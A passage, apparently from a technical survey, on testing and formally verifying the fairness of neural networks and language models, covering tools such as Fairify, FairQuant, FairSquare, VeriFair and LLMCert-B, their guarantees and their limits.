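| Adult, gender | 2.74% | 0.65% |
| German Credit, gender | 2.60% | 7.43% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 1.12% | 6.67% |

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, found a more extreme case in a network they had trained in the usual way to predict which law students would pass the bar exam. Flipping the student's gender changed the network's output for 74% of the test records.

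A search that finds no violations is much harder to interpret. If 100,000 random inputs produce no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 inputs violate the requirement. But a network in *FairQuant*'s German Credit experiments (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) has more than 435 trillion possible inputs, so up to about 13 billion violations could remain after such a test. A guided search does not give even this bound, because its inputs are not a random sample. Violations can also remain after a network is retrained on the counterexamples, as Huang and colleagues found in networks retrained with ADF and EIDIG.

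Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, tests a network for violations and can sometimes prove that there are none. It runs the network on a concrete input and records the conditions that made each neuron active or inactive. It then uses a constraint solver to find an input that meets a different set of conditions, and repeats. If PyFair works through every feasible set without finding a violation, and its encoding of the network is exact, the result is a proof. The number of sets grows so fast that PyFair usually reaches the time limit first on large networks, and Huang and colleagues report those runs as inconclusive.

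### Swapping attributes in prompts

Testers apply the same idea to language models by changing a few words in a prompt. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) traces the practice to CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. The tester writes a template with a blank, fills the blank with different names or places, and compares the results. In a fairness test, the blank holds a demographic description. Lucy and Bamman swapped the gender of a character in prompts to GPT-3, an early language model, and got stories with different topics and descriptive language.

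A language model replies in free text, so the tester has to define what counts as the same output. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the rule

sentiment(R) = sentiment(R′)

where R is the reply to the original prompt and R′ is the reply after the tester has replaced one sensitive attribute with a comparable one. Software engineers call this a metamorphic relation: it specifies how the output should respond to a known change in the input, even when nobody knows the correct output. Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, applied such rules to LLaMA and GPT models. They found differences in tone and sentiment, and some combinations of attributes exposed faults particularly often.

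A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, which complicates testing. *GenFair* (2025), which tests GPT-4.0 and Llama 3.0 (both now several generations old), removes this randomness with deterministic decoding, but the tester then sees only one of the many replies that users might get. *Exposing the Unsaid* describes an alternative method that compares the model's probability distributions for the two prompts.

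*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of language models, presents paired prompts as a way to isolate causes by changing as little of the input as possible. This works only if the tester changes one thing, but a first name can suggest a person's age and social class as well as their sex. Equal sentiment is also weak evidence of equal treatment, since two patients could get equally polite replies but only one might be advised to see a doctor.

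These tests can reveal bias in a language model but cannot certify its absence. A prompt can be almost any text, whereas a census record has 13 attributes with known ranges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* explains that auditors of large models mostly rely on heuristic searches because the formal methods that produce certificates scale poorly.

### How a proof works

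Fairify, the verifier that Biswas and Rajan built, replaces the search through individual inputs with a question about all of them at once. It makes two copies of the network, one for each person in a pair, and describes a violation as a set of constraints:

- every attribute of both people lies within its bounds, lbᵢ ≤ xᵢ, xᵢ′ ≤ ubᵢ;
- the two people agree on every attribute that is not protected, xⱼ = xⱼ′;
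- they differ on the protected attribute, xₖ ≠ xₖ′;
- the outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold, (y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0).

Fairify passes these constraints to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver returns SAT if it finds such values, which form a counterexample. It returns UNSAT if no such values exist, which means the network is fair within the bounds, and UNKNOWN if it runs out of time.

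The difficulty comes from the neurons. The solver has to consider each one in its active and its inactive state, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. The small network has one neuron in each copy, which gives four cases:

- Both copies are inactive when x is at most 0.3. Both outputs are −0.1, so there is no violation.
- Only the copy with a = 1 is active when x is between 0.3 and 0.5. The outputs are −0.1 and x − 0.4, which have opposite signs once x passes 0.4.
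- Both copies are active when x is above 0.5. The outputs are x − 0.6 and x − 0.4, which have opposite signs until x reaches 0.6.
- Only the copy with a = 0 would be active if x were both above 0.5 and at most 0.3, which is impossible.

With 100 neurons, there could be more than 10³⁰ cases. Fairify reduces the number by dividing the domain into regions, called partitions, and simplifying the network separately for each. Suppose it divides the small network's domain at 0.3 and 0.7. In the first partition, the input to the neuron ranges from 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The neuron is never active, so Fairify can remove it. The output is then y = −0.1 for everyone, and the answer is UNSAT. In the last partition, the neuron's input is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the neuron is always active and ReLU has no effect. The output is at least 0.1 for both values of a, so the answer is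 again UNSAT. In the middle partition, the neuron's input can be negative or positive, so Fairify cannot simplify the network, and the solver finds a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

The whole network is SAT if any partition is SAT, and proving that it treats all matched pairs alike requires UNSAT in every partition. Even without that full proof, the separate results here prove that the network treats matched pairs alike for scores from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1, and they show the engineer where to look for the fault.

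When this interval arithmetic cannot settle whether a neuron is ever active, Fairify uses the solver to check that neuron alone, given only the bounds of the preceding layer. Both kinds of pruning are sound, meaning that the smaller network gives exactly the same outputs within the partition. If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 simulated inputs and removes neurons that never became active and whose values are unusually small. This step is riskier because the resulting network may behave differently from the original, so a proof about the pruned network does not carry over to the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead. The proof would then apply to the deployed network, but the product would contain a different pruned network for each partition that needed this step.

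### The results on 25 networks

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks trained on the Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing data, 16 of them from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models. The networks have between 10 and 318 neurons. Without pruning, the solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. With a limit of 30 minutes per network, Fairify found counterexamples in 19 and left six unknown. It proved none of them fair over the whole domain. A second run with an hour per network and smaller partitions found counterexamples in three of the remaining six. (The paper describes the 19 as "verified", by which it means that Fairify reached an answer.)

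The results for individual partitions vary widely. Fairify proved one German Credit network fair in 199 of 201 partitions and found a violation in each of the other two. In one Bank Marketing network, it proved 394 of 510 partitions fair and found violations in 114. The census networks had 16,000 partitions each, and Fairify reached between 8 and 741 of them before time ran out.

An UNKNOWN answer from Fairify is not evidence that a network is fair. Kim and colleagues reran Fairify on the same 25 networks and then ran their own verifier, FairQuant. The protected attribute was sex for the census data and age for the other datasets. On one census network, Fairify found no counterexample in 30 minutes, while FairQuant found 25,588 in four minutes. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 25 networks, so none of them satisfies the requirement over its whole domain.

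### Measuring how much of the domain is fair

If every ordinary network fails, a yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish a network with a few violations from one with billions. Kim and colleagues' FairQuant therefore estimates what share of the domain is fair. For each part of the domain, it calculates a range of possible outputs for each value of the protected attribute. If both ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, the network treats every matched pair in that part equally. If they lie on opposite sides, every pair is a violation. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the part in half and repeats the check on each half.

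On the small network, repeated halving with simple interval arithmetic gives these results:

| Width of each piece | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/8 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 1/16 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The true shares are 80% and 20%. The proved shares are lower bounds at every stage, and further splitting brings them closer to the true values. To save time, FairQuant never splits a piece more than 20 times. After 15 splits, it also tests up to ten random pairs in each undecided piece and stops splitting that piece if any pair is a violation.

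On the 25 networks from Fairify, FairQuant proved between 19% and 99.8% of the domain fair and left the rest undecided. It proved 0% unfair in each network, despite finding up to 71,012 counterexamples in one of them, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of inputs that are violations. It settled the whole domain for seven further networks trained on Compas, where 1.8% to 2.7% of inputs are violations. The largest of the seven has 10,000 hidden neurons and took 101 seconds, while a census network with 128 hidden neurons took four minutes and still had 81% of its domain undecided. The Compas networks have six inputs and the census networks have 13, which suggests that the number of inputs can matter more than the number of neurons.

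A partition is SAT if it contains at least one violation, even if billions of its other pairs are fair. The count of SAT partitions can therefore make a network look much less fair than the share of unfair inputs does. For one German Credit network, Fairify found a violation in 194 of 201 partitions, but FairQuant proved at least 58% of the inputs fair.

FairQuant's shares can also mislead because they treat all inputs as equally likely. Ma and colleagues reported that changing age altered the output for 22% of real census records but less than 4% of random inputs, while for Bank Marketing the real share was much smaller than the random one. A certificate that covers 96% of the domain may therefore cover a very different share of real people.

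Libra, an older verifier, calculates which outputs are possible and then works backwards to find the inputs that may receive biased treatment. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) joins two copies of the network into a single "product" network, so that an existing verifier can check a pair of inputs as if it were one input. This method is complete, which means that with unlimited time it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. But the problem is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

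Work from 2026 mainly improves the underlying techniques. *NNV3* (2026) includes FairNNV, a tool that checks one record at a time. On census data, it certified 87% to 89% of records when only the protected attribute could change, and fewer when the other attributes could also change slightly. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the difference between the two copies of each neuron. The small network shows why this helps. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5 in one copy and between 0 and 0.7 in the other. Those ranges alone would allow the outputs to differ by as much as 0.7, but the inputs to the two neurons always differ by exactly 0.2, so the outputs can't differ by more than that. The method solved more of a set of 817 problems than earlier methods did, though these concerned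 robustness to small input changes, not fairness. The paper describes relational verification as "much underexplored".

| Tool | Network sizes and times in experiments | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Libra | Several hours for 20 hidden neurons | Gives no counterexamples |
| CertiFair | Two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons | Exact search can take exponential time |
| Fairify | 10 to 318 neurons, with a limit of 30 or 60 minutes | Leaves much of the domain unknown |
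| FairQuant | 9 to 10,000 hidden neurons, from 0.01 seconds to 8 minutes | Treats all inputs as equally likely |
| FairNNV | 0.72 to 0.78 seconds per record when only the protected attribute changes | Covers individual records, not the whole domain |

### Training and repairing networks so that they pass

Since ordinary training almost never produces a network that passes, several groups have built the requirement into training. Khedr and Shoukry add a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is an upper bound on how far the outputs of two similar people can differ anywhere in the domain, and if it reaches zero the network is provably fair. Otherwise they run the verifier afterwards and count the partitions that contain no counterexample. These are their results when similar people differ only in the protected attribute:

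| Dataset | Certified partitions, ordinary training | Certified partitions, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8% | 97.9% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German Credit | 14.8% | 92.6% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| Compas | 47.2% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law School | 34.2% | 70.1% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

Accuracy falls by two to four percentage points. Khedr and Shoukry also report how often each network gives the positive output, because a network that gives everyone the same answer is useless even though it meets this definition of fairness.

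The training method of Zhang and Sun starts from a network that is already fair and tries to keep it that way. They give the network tiny random weights and check it with Fairify, which proved the starting networks for all six of their datasets fair in between 2 and 38 minutes. During training, they randomise the protected attribute. If it has k possible values, each reading of a record keeps the true value with probability

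p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise substitutes one of the others at random. With two values and γ = 0, the attribute is a coin toss and carries no information. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the training updates, on average, do not favour any value of the attribute.

Flipping the protected attribute of every test record did not change the finished networks' outputs in any of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy was about 0.8% lower on average than with ordinary training, although on Compas it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the census data took 122 seconds, only 2% longer than usual, and the method also worked on a network with 8.4 million parameters.

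Zhang and Sun's theorem does not quite support their conclusion that the finished networks need no further verification, because it shows only that an update preserves fairness in expectation. Each update depends on a finite sample and may slightly favour one value of the attribute. Their bound on the probability of a large deviation shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. Individual fairness is a worst-case property, so one small deviation can create a violation somewhere in the domain. The flipped test records are good evidence that violations are rare, but a certificate would still require running a verifier on the finished network.

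Ma and colleagues repair networks after training. Their method, ProF, takes 100 training records and calculates bounds on the network's internal values for all matched versions of each record. It adjusts the earlier layers to narrow those bounds. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the last layer that keeps every version of a record on the same side of the threshold. The repair took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

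The proof covers only those 100 records and their matches, but the improvement extended beyond them. The share of real records whose output changed fell from 10.6% to 0.4% on average, and the share of random inputs fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. These percentages are measurements, so an engineer should report them separately from the proof.

### What a proof about matched pairs is worth

A diagnostic model that misses a disease in both members of every matched pair still passes, because the requirement is equal treatment, not correct treatment. The requirement can also be wrong for a medical model, because the likelihood of a disease sometimes depends on sex and age. It is hard to state for a pedestrian detector, whose input is an image with no separate entry for skin tone or age, so image-based tests have to alter the picture itself. Biswas and Rajan note that models trained on images or text would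 need a different approach to verification.

Proxies are a more basic problem. A lender that sorts applicants by postcode can hold a valid certificate and still turn down most applicants of one race. An engineer could get the same guarantee without a proof by deleting the protected attribute and retraining. A matched-pair certificate is therefore most useful to an auditor who must examine a finished network that takes the protected attribute as an input.

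*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measures reliance on proxies separately. Its "net preference" applies one group's acceptance rule to both groups and compares the acceptance rates. If the small network applied the threshold of 0.6 to everyone, it would pass every matched-pair test. But if 50% of one group and 30% of the other scored above 0.6, its net preference would still be 0.20. In the paper's experiments, shuffling the protected attribute during training reduced the number of outputs that changed when the attribute was flipped, but reduced net preference much less. Adding training examples whose outputs had changed when the attribute was flipped reduced both.

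One reply to the proxy objection is to allow some tolerance on the other attributes. Biswas and Rajan ran queries in which two people counted as similar even if, for example, their marital status differed. The network must then give the same answer when race and marital status change together, so the query can catch cases where marital status acts as a proxy for race. They found more counterexamples this way, as expected with a stricter requirement.

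Tolerance on a numerical attribute can make the test too strict, however. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income above $30,000 and never looks at race, and the tolerance is $500. If an applicant of one race with an income of $29,900 is refused and an applicant of another race with $30,100 is approved, that counts as a violation. Any income threshold has the same problem. If possible incomes lie closer together than the tolerance, the lender can pass everywhere only if income makes no difference to the decision. In the CertiFair experiments on law students, adding tolerance increased the loss of accuracy from about 3 percentage points to nearly 8, and the verifier could certify only 52% of partitions. The original definition by Dwork and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares probabilities, which can change gradually, instead of yes-or-no answers.

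Matched pairs can also include people who could not exist. The census data have a relationship attribute with the values "husband" and "wife", so flipping only the sex of a married man produces a female husband. In the German Credit data, Zhang and Sun mention, a single attribute records both sex and personal status, with values such as "male, single" and "female, divorced/separated/married". A tester therefore cannot change a person's sex without also changing the recorded marital status. Other counterexamples involve people who could exist but are unlikely, such as two 89-year-olds who each work 59 hours a week, a pair found by Fairify.

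Khedr and Shoukry show the risk of checking only people who resemble those in the training data. They checked census networks twice, first in the neighbourhood of the training records and then across the whole domain. With a tolerance of 0.07 on attributes scaled from 0 to 1, the first check certified 100% and the second only 57%, so all the violations were far from the training data. These violations matter only if people like that will ever use the system, and we cannot tell whether they will from training data that leave out part of the population.

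Gaps in the training data can also limit what the proof covers. Fairify needs a lower and an upper limit for every attribute, and Biswas and Rajan took these from the training data. If the data contain nobody over 75, the proof does not apply to anyone aged 76. Balashankar and Lees found no single women in the German Credit data, so a verifier that allowed only the combinations in those records would never check how the network treats single women. A safer source for the limits is the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work. The system can then reject any input outside those limits or pass it to a person.

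Limits on single attributes still admit unlikely combinations, so Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues weight each violation by the probability that such a person exists. In the small network, the unweighted measure is 0.2, the width of the interval between 0.4 and 0.6. If 1% of the people with a = 1 have scores in that interval, the weighted measure is 0.01, and if 30% do, it is 0.30. The calculation quickly becomes impractical, since 11 continuous attributes with ten intervals each give 10¹¹ regions. It also needs a probability distribution over people, which Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues estimated from the datasets. They also suggest using external demographic data, which would be better if the training data leave some people out.

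## Certifying group fairness under an assumed population

The hiring program in the first section showed that a group fairness result depends on the population model as well as the component. The same is true of the small network from the previous section, which approves people with a = 0 when their score x is above 0.6 and people with a = 1 when it is above 0.4:

| Assumed population | Approval rate, a = 0 | Approval rate, a = 1 | Ratio | 80% rule |
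|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Fails |
| In both groups, 5% of scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and the rest split evenly on either side | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.90 | Passes |
| Half of those with a = 0 score above 0.6, and half of those with a = 1 score above 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Passes |

The network is the same in every row. In the second row, few people have scores between the two thresholds. In the third, people with a = 0 have higher scores, which exactly offsets the stricter threshold the network applies to them. A certificate of group fairness therefore holds only for the specific network and population it was computed for.

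### Adding up weighted regions

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, present a verifier called FairSquare that takes two programs as input. One is the component. The other is the population model, a short program that generates a random person. Their example is an earlier version of the hiring program from the first section. The component hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else with enough experience to make up for a lower-ranked one. The population model places applicants from a minority five ranks lower on average. The requirement is

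Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | majority) > 0.9

FairSquare translates both programs into logical formulas. Together these describe, for example, the region of inputs that belong to minority applicants who get the job. The probability of drawing such an applicant is the region's volume, weighted by how common each input is. Most regions are too irregular for a simple formula, but the probability of a box is easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within the box's range for that input. FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find boxes that fit inside the region without overlapping, and adds up their probabilities.

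Suppose a component approves anyone whose two test scores add up to more than 1, and each score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Half the population qualifies, but the qualifying region is a triangle, which no finite number of boxes can fill. The box where both scores exceed 0.5 has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two boxes with sides of 0.25 raise the total to 0.375, and four with sides of 0.125 raise it to 0.4375. Matching boxes in the refused region account for another 0.4375, so the approval rate is between 0.4375 and 0.5625. More boxes bring the two bounds closer.

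FairSquare computes lower and upper bounds that always contain the exact ratio and converge on it. It stops when both are on the same side of the limit. In the hiring example, the upper bound fell below 0.9, which proved the program unfair. When Albarghouthi and colleagues changed the program to count each year of experience five times as heavily, the lower bound rose above 0.9, so the new version was fair under the same population model.

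FairSquare's drawback is that it is slow. Albarghouthi and colleagues tested it on 39 problems, pairing each of 13 programs that predict income from census data with each of three population models. It settled 32 within its time limits, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair. It could not settle the largest neural network, which had three inputs and two hidden neurons, under any of the population models.

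In the first population model, all attributes were independent, and FairSquare found every program it could decide to be fair. The other two models included correlations, and FairSquare found several decision trees unfair under them, although none used sex as an input. Assuming independence removes every proxy for sex, so a program that ignores sex always passes. A verifier that makes this assumption can detect only direct use of the protected attribute, which a matched-pair test would also find.

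Albarghouthi and colleagues repaired one of the unfair trees with a simple form of affirmative action. When the original tree would give a woman the lower salary, the repaired tree has a 15% chance of giving her the higher one. The new tree passed under all three population models, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 76%. But a woman can now get the higher salary where an otherwise identical man would not, so the tree no longer satisfies the matched-pair definition of individual fairness.

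FairSquare reports only whether the ratio is above or below a limit. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) describes a method that estimates the ratio itself, but without a statistical guarantee on the size of the error.

### Sampling until the answer is clear

VeriFair, the tool that Bastani and colleagues built, generates people from the population model, runs the component on each and counts the approvals. This tells it nothing with certainty, but it can make the chance of a wrong verdict extremely small. The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 16* (2024) states as follows. If μ is the true approval rate in a group and μ̂ is the rate among n sampled people, then with probability at least 1 − δ

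|μ̂ − μ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

To show that the small network with evenly spread scores has a ratio below 0.8, when its actual ratio is 0.67, a tester has to know both approval rates to within about 0.044. Under the inequality, this takes about 1,110 people from each group if the tester accepts a 5% chance of error, and about 6,180 if the tester accepts only one chance in ten billion. The accepted chance of error is 500 million times smaller in the second case, but the sample is less than six times as large. The population model generates these people on demand, so the larger sample requires only more computing time.

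Hoeffding's inequality requires the tester to fix n in advance, but the right n depends on the unknown ratio. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first clear answer is invalid, because each check adds another chance of a false verdict. VeriFair therefore uses an adaptive version of the inequality. The adaptive version's margins are somewhat wider, but they hold for all sample sizes at once, so the tool can sample until it has an answer.

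VeriFair may take a long time to finish if the ratio is close to the limit of 0.8. Suppose 45% of people score above 0.6 and another 11% score between 0.4 and 0.6. The small network then has a ratio of 0.804, and proving that it passes at the stricter error level would take samples of nearly 10 million people per group. If the ratio were exactly 0.8, VeriFair would never stop. FairSquare has the same problem, because its bounds would get closer to 0.8 without ever passing it.

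Bastani and colleagues set the chance of error at one in ten billion and ran VeriFair on the 39 FairSquare problems. VeriFair settled each one in under 200 seconds, while FairSquare timed out on four after 15 minutes.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a much larger network, which recognises dogs in people's sketches. They required it to recognise dogs drawn by people outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn by Americans. For the population model, they trained two other networks to generate sketches, one on American drawings and the other on everyone else's. The networks had about 16 million parameters in total. After ten minutes and 28,000 sketches, VeriFair found that the recogniser failed the requirement, with a ratio of about 0.59. When they lowered the required ratio from 0.85 to 0.59, VeriFair had not reached a verdict after 96 hours.

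The one-in-ten-billion chance of error in the sketch experiment covers only random sampling, not the possibility that the population model is wrong. If the second generator is simply worse at drawing dogs, the recogniser could fail the test even though it works equally well on real drawings from both groups. The generator is itself learned, so how well it imitates a group depends on the training data from that group.

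### Learning a Markov chain from the network

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, also sample inputs, but use the samples to build a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. For the small network, the chain could have a starting state, a state for each value of a, and the two outcomes "approved" and "refused". Each sampled person traces a path through the chain. The estimated probability of moving from a = 0 to "approved" is the number of people who made that move divided by the number who reached a = 0.

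Sampling continues until each state has enough visits for its estimates to be accurate. A standard model-checking algorithm then calculates the probability of reaching each outcome from each group, and the network passes if no two groups differ by more than 0.10. The small network fails when scores are evenly spread, with a gap of 0.20, and passes in the second population, with a gap of 0.05.

A chain with only these states contains the same approval rates that VeriFair estimates, but adding states for other attributes or for neurons can also show where a gap arises. In a census network, capital gains contributed most to the gap between men and women. Sun and colleagues adjusted the weights of the ten most influential neurons and reduced that gap from 3.1 to 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.1%. The same adjustment worked less well for age in a German Credit network,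 where the gap shrank from 16.8 to 11.3 points and remained over the limit.

The German Credit network's result also depended on how the groups were defined. The network failed when Sun and colleagues compared all the age groups. For a later comparison with VeriFair, they merged the ages into two groups and used VeriFair's suggested tolerance, and the network passed.

By default, the method draws every attribute uniformly at random, so its results have the same weakness as FairQuant's shares. In the census example, the network gave the positive output to 85% of the women and 88% of the men generated this way, although high earners are a minority in the real data. The method can sample from a realistic distribution if the tester supplies one.

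| Tool | Guarantee under the assumed population | Largest networks in the experiments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | Bounds are never wrong | Two hidden neurons | Often seconds or minutes, but no answer for seven of 39 problems |
| VeriFair | At most one chance in ten billion of a wrong verdict | About 16 million parameters, including the population model | About 10 minutes |
| Markov chain | 90% confidence that the gap is accurate to within 0.01 | Six-layer networks and a small recurrent text classifier | 1 to 7 seconds, or about half an hour for text |

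Sun and colleagues report that VeriFair took 62 times as long as their method on average. This comparison overstates their method's advantage, because a 10% chance of error is a much weaker guarantee than the one VeriFair gave in its own experiments.

### Bounds that allow for a different population

No population model is exactly right, so a certificate is more useful if it covers a range of populations. In *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider every population within a chosen Hellinger distance of the training data's distribution. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They keep only the populations in which true cases are equally common in every group, since demographic parity and equalized odds can then both hold. The certificate is an upper limit on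 the component's average loss in any of these populations.

The simpler version assumes that only the shares of groups and true cases change. Let p(s, y) be the share of the training data with group s and outcome y, and E(s, y) the component's error rate for those people. In the new population, let k(s) be the share of group s and r(y) the share of people with outcome y. The certificate for distance ρ is the largest value of

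Σ k(s) r(y) E(s, y)

for which

Σ √(p(s, y) k(s) r(y)) ≥ 1 − ρ²

The screening component from the first section has an error rate of 10% for every combination of group and outcome except true cases in group B, where it is 30%. Its overall error rate is 10.4%. True cases are twice as common in group B as in group A, and the nearest population with equal base rates is at a distance of about 0.03, so a smaller distance gives no certificate. At a distance of 0.2, the worst population has about a quarter of its people in group B, and about a quarter of each group are true cases. The overall error rate there is 11.3%, which is the certified upper bound.

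The bound is on average loss, so it looks reassuring even for a component that misses 30% of true cases in group B. Kang and colleagues also prove a more useful result for fairness. If the error rate is at most ε for every combination of group and outcome, demographic parity and equalized odds both hold to within ε in these populations. For a safety function, the certificate should therefore bound each of these error rates separately.

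In the more general version, the people within each combination of group and outcome can change too. This is closer to what happens when a medical model moves to a new hospital, where patients of the same sex and diagnosis may be older or sicker. The resulting bound is valid but looser. When Kang and colleagues compared both bounds with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated populations, the simpler bound was close to the worst loss they found, and the general one was further from it.

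Neither version gives engineers a way to choose the distance. The certificate covers only populations within that distance of the training data, so if those data leave out part of the population, the real population may lie well outside the certified range. Estimating how far outside requires data from the people left out.

### Certificates that allow for errors in the training data

Training data can also have wrong labels or missing records. Some certificates guarantee that a particular person's result would stay the same if a limited number of these faults were corrected. Proving this by brute force would require retraining the component on every possible corrected dataset. If the data includes 1,000 women and up to 1% of their labels are wrong, there are more than 10²³ such datasets, according to *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi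 and D'Antoni, 2021).

The method instead runs the training algorithm once on ranges of numbers. Suppose a hiring decision tree accepts anyone with a test score above 3 because four of the five past candidates with such scores were labelled positive. If at most one Black candidate in the data was wrongly rejected, the share of positive labels above the cut-off is between 4/5 and 5/5. If correcting such a label would not move the cut-off, every possible tree accepts a new candidate with a score of 7, so the method can certify that result.

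The method can handle missing records, wrong labels and records that should not be there, and it can restrict the fault to one group. Meyer and colleagues tested it on data about drug use (1,262 training records), Compas (4,629) and Adult (32,561). The table gives the share of test predictions they could certify:

| Fault allowed for | Drug use | Compas | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of records missing | 94.5% | 52.9% | 72.8% |
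| 1% of records missing | 85.1% | 9.2% | Out of memory |
| 0.2% of labels wrong | 94.5% | 47.8% | 70.2% |
| 1% of labels wrong | 7.1% | 3.0% | Out of memory |

These faults are small. In Compas, 0.2% of the labels is about nine people. In the earlier screening example, four undiagnosed patients made up 0.4% of the 1,000 records but 20% of the true cases in group B, which was enough to hide most of the gap between the groups. With 0.4% of labels wrong, Meyer and colleagues could certify only 20.6% of predictions on Compas.

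The certified share also differed between groups. At that same 0.4%, Meyer and colleagues could certify predictions for 50.4% of white women, 38.8% of white men and no Black people. Because the method sometimes fails to certify a stable prediction, they checked the pattern by changing labels at random and retraining, and again found more unstable predictions for Black people. The racial gap also depended on which label errors they assumed. It remained large at higher levels of error when they allowed for wrongly positive labels among Black people, but almost disappeared when they allowed for wrongly negative labels among white people.

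*Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) provides similar certificates for nearest-neighbour models, which find the K training records most similar to a new person and output their most common label. If up to 10 labels may be wrong, a vote of 26 to 4 is safe because the worst case is 16 to 14, but a vote of 24 to 6 could become 14 to 16. The choice of K also depends on the labels, so the method checks every K that the training procedure might have chosen.

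Li and colleagues allowed for one wrong label in datasets of 52 and 649 people, 10 in datasets of 1,000 and 10,500, and 50 in datasets of 30,000 and 48,842. They certified between 33% and 95% of test predictions. The share was 76% on Adult, the largest dataset. It fell to 53% when the prediction also had to stay the same after a change of gender, and to 44% when numerical attributes could also vary by 1% of their range.

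A group can have a high share of certified predictions even when the data represent it poorly. With race and gender both protected on Adult, Li and colleagues certified 67% of predictions for women who were not white, the smallest group, and 33% to 35% for the other groups. One explanation they offer is that people in a small group have few close neighbours, so a small change in their own attributes rarely alters which records are nearest, which helps keep their predictions stable.

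All of these certificates concern stability, not accuracy. Meyer and colleagues warn that their tool may certify that a model will always give a particular person the wrong label.

### Statistical certificates for language models

Certifying a language model requires a distribution over prompts instead of a distribution over people. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMCert-B, which samples sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The certificate gives high-confidence upper and lower bounds on the probability that the model's replies to a random set are unbiased.

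*Lumos* (2025), a general framework for certifying language models, sets out the procedure step by step:

1. Take a pair of prompts that are identical except for, say, the subject's gender.
2. Draw a random prefix designed to elicit bias and add it to both prompts.
3. Give both prompts to the language model.
4. Pass the two replies to a separate classifier, which decides whether they differ in meaning in a way that amounts to bias.
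5. Repeat with new prefixes and calculate bounds from the share of unbiased results.

If 100 random prefixes all produce unbiased replies, for example, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true probability of an unbiased reply is at least 97%. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so the model's size affects only how much computation it takes. This makes it much more practical for language models than the proofs in the previous section.

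The guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution of prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues found vulnerabilities in leading models using prefixes that took little computation to generate, but ordinary users write different prompts, and an attacker would search for the worst prefix instead of drawing one at random. A model could have a 97% certificate and still give biased replies to every prompt on a particular medical topic, if that topic is rare in the distribution. The result also depends on the classifier in step 4. If it misses a kind of bias, drawing more samples will tighten the bounds but won't correct the error.

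### Monitoring and correcting live decisions

Bastani and colleagues point out that once a system is in use, VeriFair can run on data from real people as they arrive, instead of on a population model. An unfair component might then operate for a while, but VeriFair would eventually detect the unfairness.

In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) assume that a system and the people it interacts with behave like a Markov chain with unknown probabilities. They developed monitors that update an estimate of a fairness measure, such as demographic parity or equal opportunity, and its error bound after each event.

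Some of their monitors give pointwise bounds, which hold with the stated confidence at any one moment, while others give uniform bounds, which hold with that confidence at all moments simultaneously. An operator who checks the monitor once can use a pointwise bound, but one who watches it all year and plans to act on the first alarm needs a uniform bound, for the same reason that VeriFair needs an adaptive inequality. Uniform bounds are wider. After 1,000 decisions about one group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a pointwise 95% margin of ±0.04 for the approval rate. One simple way to make the bound uniform is to divide the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin to ±0.09.

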